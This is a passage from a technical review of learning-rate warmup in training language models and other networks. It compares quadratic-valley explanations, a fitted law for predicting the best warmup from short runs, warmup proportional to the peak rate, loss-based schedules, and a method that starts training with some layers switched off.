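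The quadratic model also gives no reason to put the low rates at the start. Each step multiplies the error by a factor that depends on that step's learning rate, so the order of the rates doesn't affect the final error. Decaying the rate to zero at the end of training would remove the error across the valley just as well as warmup. In the example above, each step of linear decay would shorten the best warmup by about 0.94 of a step.

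Topollai and Choromanska continued runs of the 100-million-parameter model from five points between 8,000 and 128,000 steps, adding 5,000 steps of linear decay to each. The quadratic predicts that this decay should shorten the best warmup by almost 5,000 steps. Instead, the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons and got longer in the other eight. A small shift could have gone unnoticed because the tested warmups were thousands of steps apart, but a shift in the opposite direction is hard to reconcile with a fixed quadratic. The order of the learning rates evidently matters in real training.

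Changing curvature, as in the curvature account, is one possible reason. Mini-batch noise is another, and it works even when the curvature is constant. Consider a sharp direction that holds all the initial error and a flat direction that has none. Sampling noise moves a little error from the sharp direction to the flat one at every step. For each unit of error that a step removes from the sharp direction, the amount that leaks into the flat one is

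(ε/B) · a / (2 − (1 + 2/B)a)

where a is the learning rate times the sharp curvature, ε is the flat curvature as a fraction of the sharp one, and B is the batch size. With ε = 0.02 and B = 2, the leak is 0.33% at a = 0.4 and 0.06% at a = 0.1. Small steps leak less, and leaked error lasts a long time because the flat direction is slow to shrink. With these values and a peak of a = 0.4, a 20-step warmup gives a higher loss than no warmup until step 25, then settles at about a quarter of it.

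### Predicting the best warmup from short runs

To choose a warmup in practice, Topollai and Choromanska fit a formula to the measured losses. For warmup W and training length T,

L(W, T) = L∞ + Aτ^−p + Kτ^−q (W + w₀)^−s, with τ = T − W/2

τ counts training in peak-rate steps, so each warmup step counts as half. The second term describes the ordinary decrease in loss during training, which a longer warmup delays. The third is the leftover error, which a longer warmup reduces. The constant w₀, fixed at 32 steps, keeps the formula finite when there is no warmup, and the other six constants are fitted separately for each model size and peak rate. When the best warmup is short compared with the run, it grows in proportion to T^β, where β = (p + 1 − q)/(s + 1). With β = 0.5, the best warmup doubles when the run is four times as long.

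The quadratic motivates the form of this law, but the last term is an approximation that holds near one reference point, so the law is best judged as a curve fit. Topollai and Choromanska fitted it to the first 32,000 steps of training and used it to pick warmups for runs of 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 128,000 steps. They scored each choice by its regret, which is how much higher the loss was than with the best tested warmup. This table gives the average regret in thousandths of a unit of loss:

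| Way of choosing the warmup | Tuned on every short run | Tuned on three short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted law | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Same law, fitted to differences between losses | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Keep the best share from the short runs | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Keep the best number of steps from the short runs | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Always about 1,000 steps | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Always about 10% of training | 12.6 | 12.6 |

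Both untuned rules are clearly worse than the law. But someone who has already tried many warmups on short runs doesn't need the law, because reusing the best warmup share from those runs does about as well. The law is useful when there are only three short runs, with warmups of 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps. These runs still take 96,000 steps in total, three quarters of the length of the longest run they help to plan.

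The saving is more convincing for longer runs. Topollai and Choromanska used runs of 50,000 or 75,000 steps to choose warmups for million-step runs of the 100-million-parameter model, with smaller batches. These are the final losses, with the law's choices taken from the 75,000-step fits:

| Peak rate | Loss with 1,000 steps of warmup | Loss with 10% | Warmup from the law | Loss with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
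| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 1,200 steps | 3.312 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 160,000 | 3.336 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 392,900 | 3.303 |

The best warmup ranges from 0.12% to 39% of the same run, depending on the peak learning rate. But the lowest loss in the table is only 0.008 below that of an ordinary peak of 0.0005 with 1,000 steps of warmup, a difference of less than 1% in perplexity. A developer therefore loses very little by using a moderate peak and a short warmup. The regrets are also small because, in 124 of 132 comparisons at later lengths, at least two of the tested warmups came within 0.005 of the best loss.

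### Longer warmup for a higher peak

Zhou and colleagues measured an early fall in sharpness and derived a simpler rule from it, which is to lengthen the warmup in proportion to the peak learning rate. They varied both in LLaMA-style models trained on batches of 7.8 million tokens. Between peaks of about 0.0005 and 0.004, the warmup with the lowest validation loss grew in proportion to the peak, reaching 1,024 steps at 0.004. At 0.008 the rule gives 2,048 steps, but the best warmup was still 1,024. They may have missed a longer optimum, because 1,024 steps was the longest warmup they tried in a separate test at that peak, and both tests may have used the same range. They also ran the sweep on GPT-2 and again recommend longer warmups for higher peaks.

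If warmup length is proportional to the peak learning rate, every run raises the rate at the same speed, here about 4·10⁻⁶ per step, and a higher peak only makes warmup longer. This makes sense if the loss flattens at a pace that doesn't depend on the warmup schedule, and the learning rate has to stay below a limit that rises as the loss flattens. The proportionality doesn't prove this mechanism, because anything else that makes a fast early rise harmful would give the same rule.

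The rule also leaves out the length of training. For the smallest model in Topollai and Choromanska's grid, doubling the peak learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 roughly doubled the best warmup for a 128,000-step run, as the rule predicts. A further fivefold increase, to 0.005, made the best warmup 20 times as long. Their batches were about 60 times smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

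Warmup length also affects whether a learning rate tuned on a narrow model can be reused on a wider one. Developers tune on the narrow model because a search on the full-sized one would take too much compute. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, learning rates transferred across widths only when warmup took up 10% or more of training, at least twenty times the usual share. A warmup that is long enough for one model may therefore be too short for a study that compares several widths.

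### Schedules that follow the loss

Some theorists derive warmup from an assumption about curvature instead of measuring the best length. Alimisis and colleagues, who assume that the sharpness is at most H₀ + H₁(L − L*), where L* is the minimum loss, use the schedule

η = 1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁(L − L*))

With the earlier example values of H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 4, and a loss that starts 10 above its minimum, the rate rises from 0.0012 to 0.1 over the run, a factor of 81. A fixed rate has to be small enough for the sharp start, which slows down every later step too. The schedule is provably faster because it is slow only at the start.

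Nobody knows H₀, H₁ or L* in a real run, so the experiments used a simpler rule with one constant, C:

η = η_peak / max(1, L/C)

The rate reaches its peak when the loss falls to C. For a language model that starts at a loss of 10.8, C = 4 gives a first step at 37% of the peak rate. This schedule matched a tuned linear warmup in experiments on language models of 70 to 410 million parameters, with C between 3.5 and 4.5, and on a small vision transformer. Since it skips the lowest learning rates of a linear warmup, those rates are probably not essential.

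The assumption holds for only part of training. When Alimisis and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model with plain mini-batch gradient descent at several constant learning rates, the curvature fell during about the first 20% of the total reduction in loss and then rose. The change came at the same loss for every rate and both initializations they tried. The schedule with C = 4 keeps the rate below its peak for much longer, until the loss has fallen from 10.8 to 4, so it may work for a reason other than the one in the proof.

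Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, a different group from the designers of RAdam, allow the curvature to depend on a power of the loss gap:

sharpness ≤ K₀ + K(L − L*)^r

They prove that gradient descent on such losses converges faster with a rising learning rate, in special cases by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. On a two-parameter loss with a valley that gets exponentially steep far from its floor, both their schedule and a linear warmup were much faster than the best constant rate. The gain nearly disappeared on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum, which reached 85.9% accuracy with their schedule, 85.8% with linear warmup and 85.6% with no warmup. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points. The theory covers neither momentum nor Adam, so it has little direct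 bearing on transformers.

Riabinin and colleagues work with Muon, Lion and normalized SGD. The fixed-size steps of these optimizers overshoot near a minimum, so the rate has to come down again at the end. Their schedule does both. With Δ for the gap L − L*, it is proportional to

Δ / (K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²)

If K₀ = K₂ = 1 and K₁ = 0, the formula gives 0.10 when the gap is 10, 0.5 when the gap is 1, and 0.10 again when the gap is 0.1, so it produces both warmup and decay.

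In practice they set the three constants from the peak rate, a starting rate (typically a hundredth of the peak) and the shape of a standard schedule near its peak. The formula controls the rate until the loss reaches the point where the rate should peak, and then an ordinary decay takes over. They compared this schedule with a sweep of hand-picked warmup lengths on LLaMA-style models of 124 and 210 million parameters. It matched or beat the best hand-picked length with all three optimizers and with batches of both 32 and 256 sequences. Lion diverged when the hand-picked warmup was too short, but not with the automatic schedule.

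The method requires a guess at the final loss L*. For the 124-million-parameter model, any guess between 3 and 4 beat the best hand-tuned warmup, while guesses of 0 or of 5 and above did noticeably worse. A developer who has earlier runs for reference can easily guess within that range.

These experiments are good evidence that a developer can use the loss to decide when to stop warming up. They are weaker evidence about sharpness, because the schedules would also work if some other early problem faded as the loss fell. They also conflict with the longest warmups that Topollai and Choromanska measured. If the learning rate should peak when the loss reaches a certain value, the best warmup takes the same number of steps however long training continues afterwards. That fits their results at low peak rates but not at high ones.

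### Starting higher or starting shallower

On the quadratic valley, steps below the critical learning rate are useful, although Kalra and Barkeshli's shortcut of starting warmup at that rate instead of at zero assumes they are wasted. At the point (1, 1) the critical rate is 0.1, so with the shortcut a run with a peak of 0.098 would skip warmup entirely and lose the steps near 0.05 that remove the error across the valley.

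The shortcut did no harm on CIFAR-10, but that test used a small image network and doesn't rule out harm to language models at high peak learning rates. The shortcut also saves very little training at ordinary warmup lengths. If the critical rate were a quarter of the peak, it would have shortened OLMo 2's main training stage by about 0.05%. Its main advantage, as with GI-Adam, which builds a warmup into Adam's divisors, is that there is less to tune.

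Ramasinghe and colleagues change the network instead of the learning rate. Their method, architecture warm-up, starts training with some layers switched off and switches them on later. It is based on their finding that curvature spikes during warmup are worse in deeper models. Adam's stability threshold of 38/η is lowest when the learning rate η peaks, so the network should have the least curvature then. As the rate decays, the threshold rises and more layers can be switched on. In the earlier example of their upper bound on sharpness, running 8 layers instead of 32 lowers the bound about a hundredfold, though the actual reduction in sharpness may be much smaller.

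Ramasinghe and colleagues constrain all the weights of a transformer block to zero, then release the layers on a preset schedule so that the curvature rises smoothly. It would be simpler to hold only each layer's output weights at zero, and the layer would still pass its input through unchanged, because a transformer layer adds its output to its input. But they point out that the rest of the layer would keep its random starting weights, so its internal signals could already be large when the output weights are released. Even a tiny change in the output weights would then add a lot of untrained signal at once, and the network's sensitivity could jump. Their method keeps the computation graph the same throughout, which makes it easy to add to existing training code.

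They report that this reduced instability more than existing stabilization techniques did, allowed a wider range of learning rates and did not slow convergence. The method is more a supplement to learning-rate warmup than a replacement, because the shallow phase coincides with an ordinary warmup.

The method was designed to lower curvature, so its success supports the curvature account. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a network with fewer active layers also has different gradients and its output changes less at each step. Releasing the layers during warmup instead of after it would test the timing, which is the most specific part of the argument.
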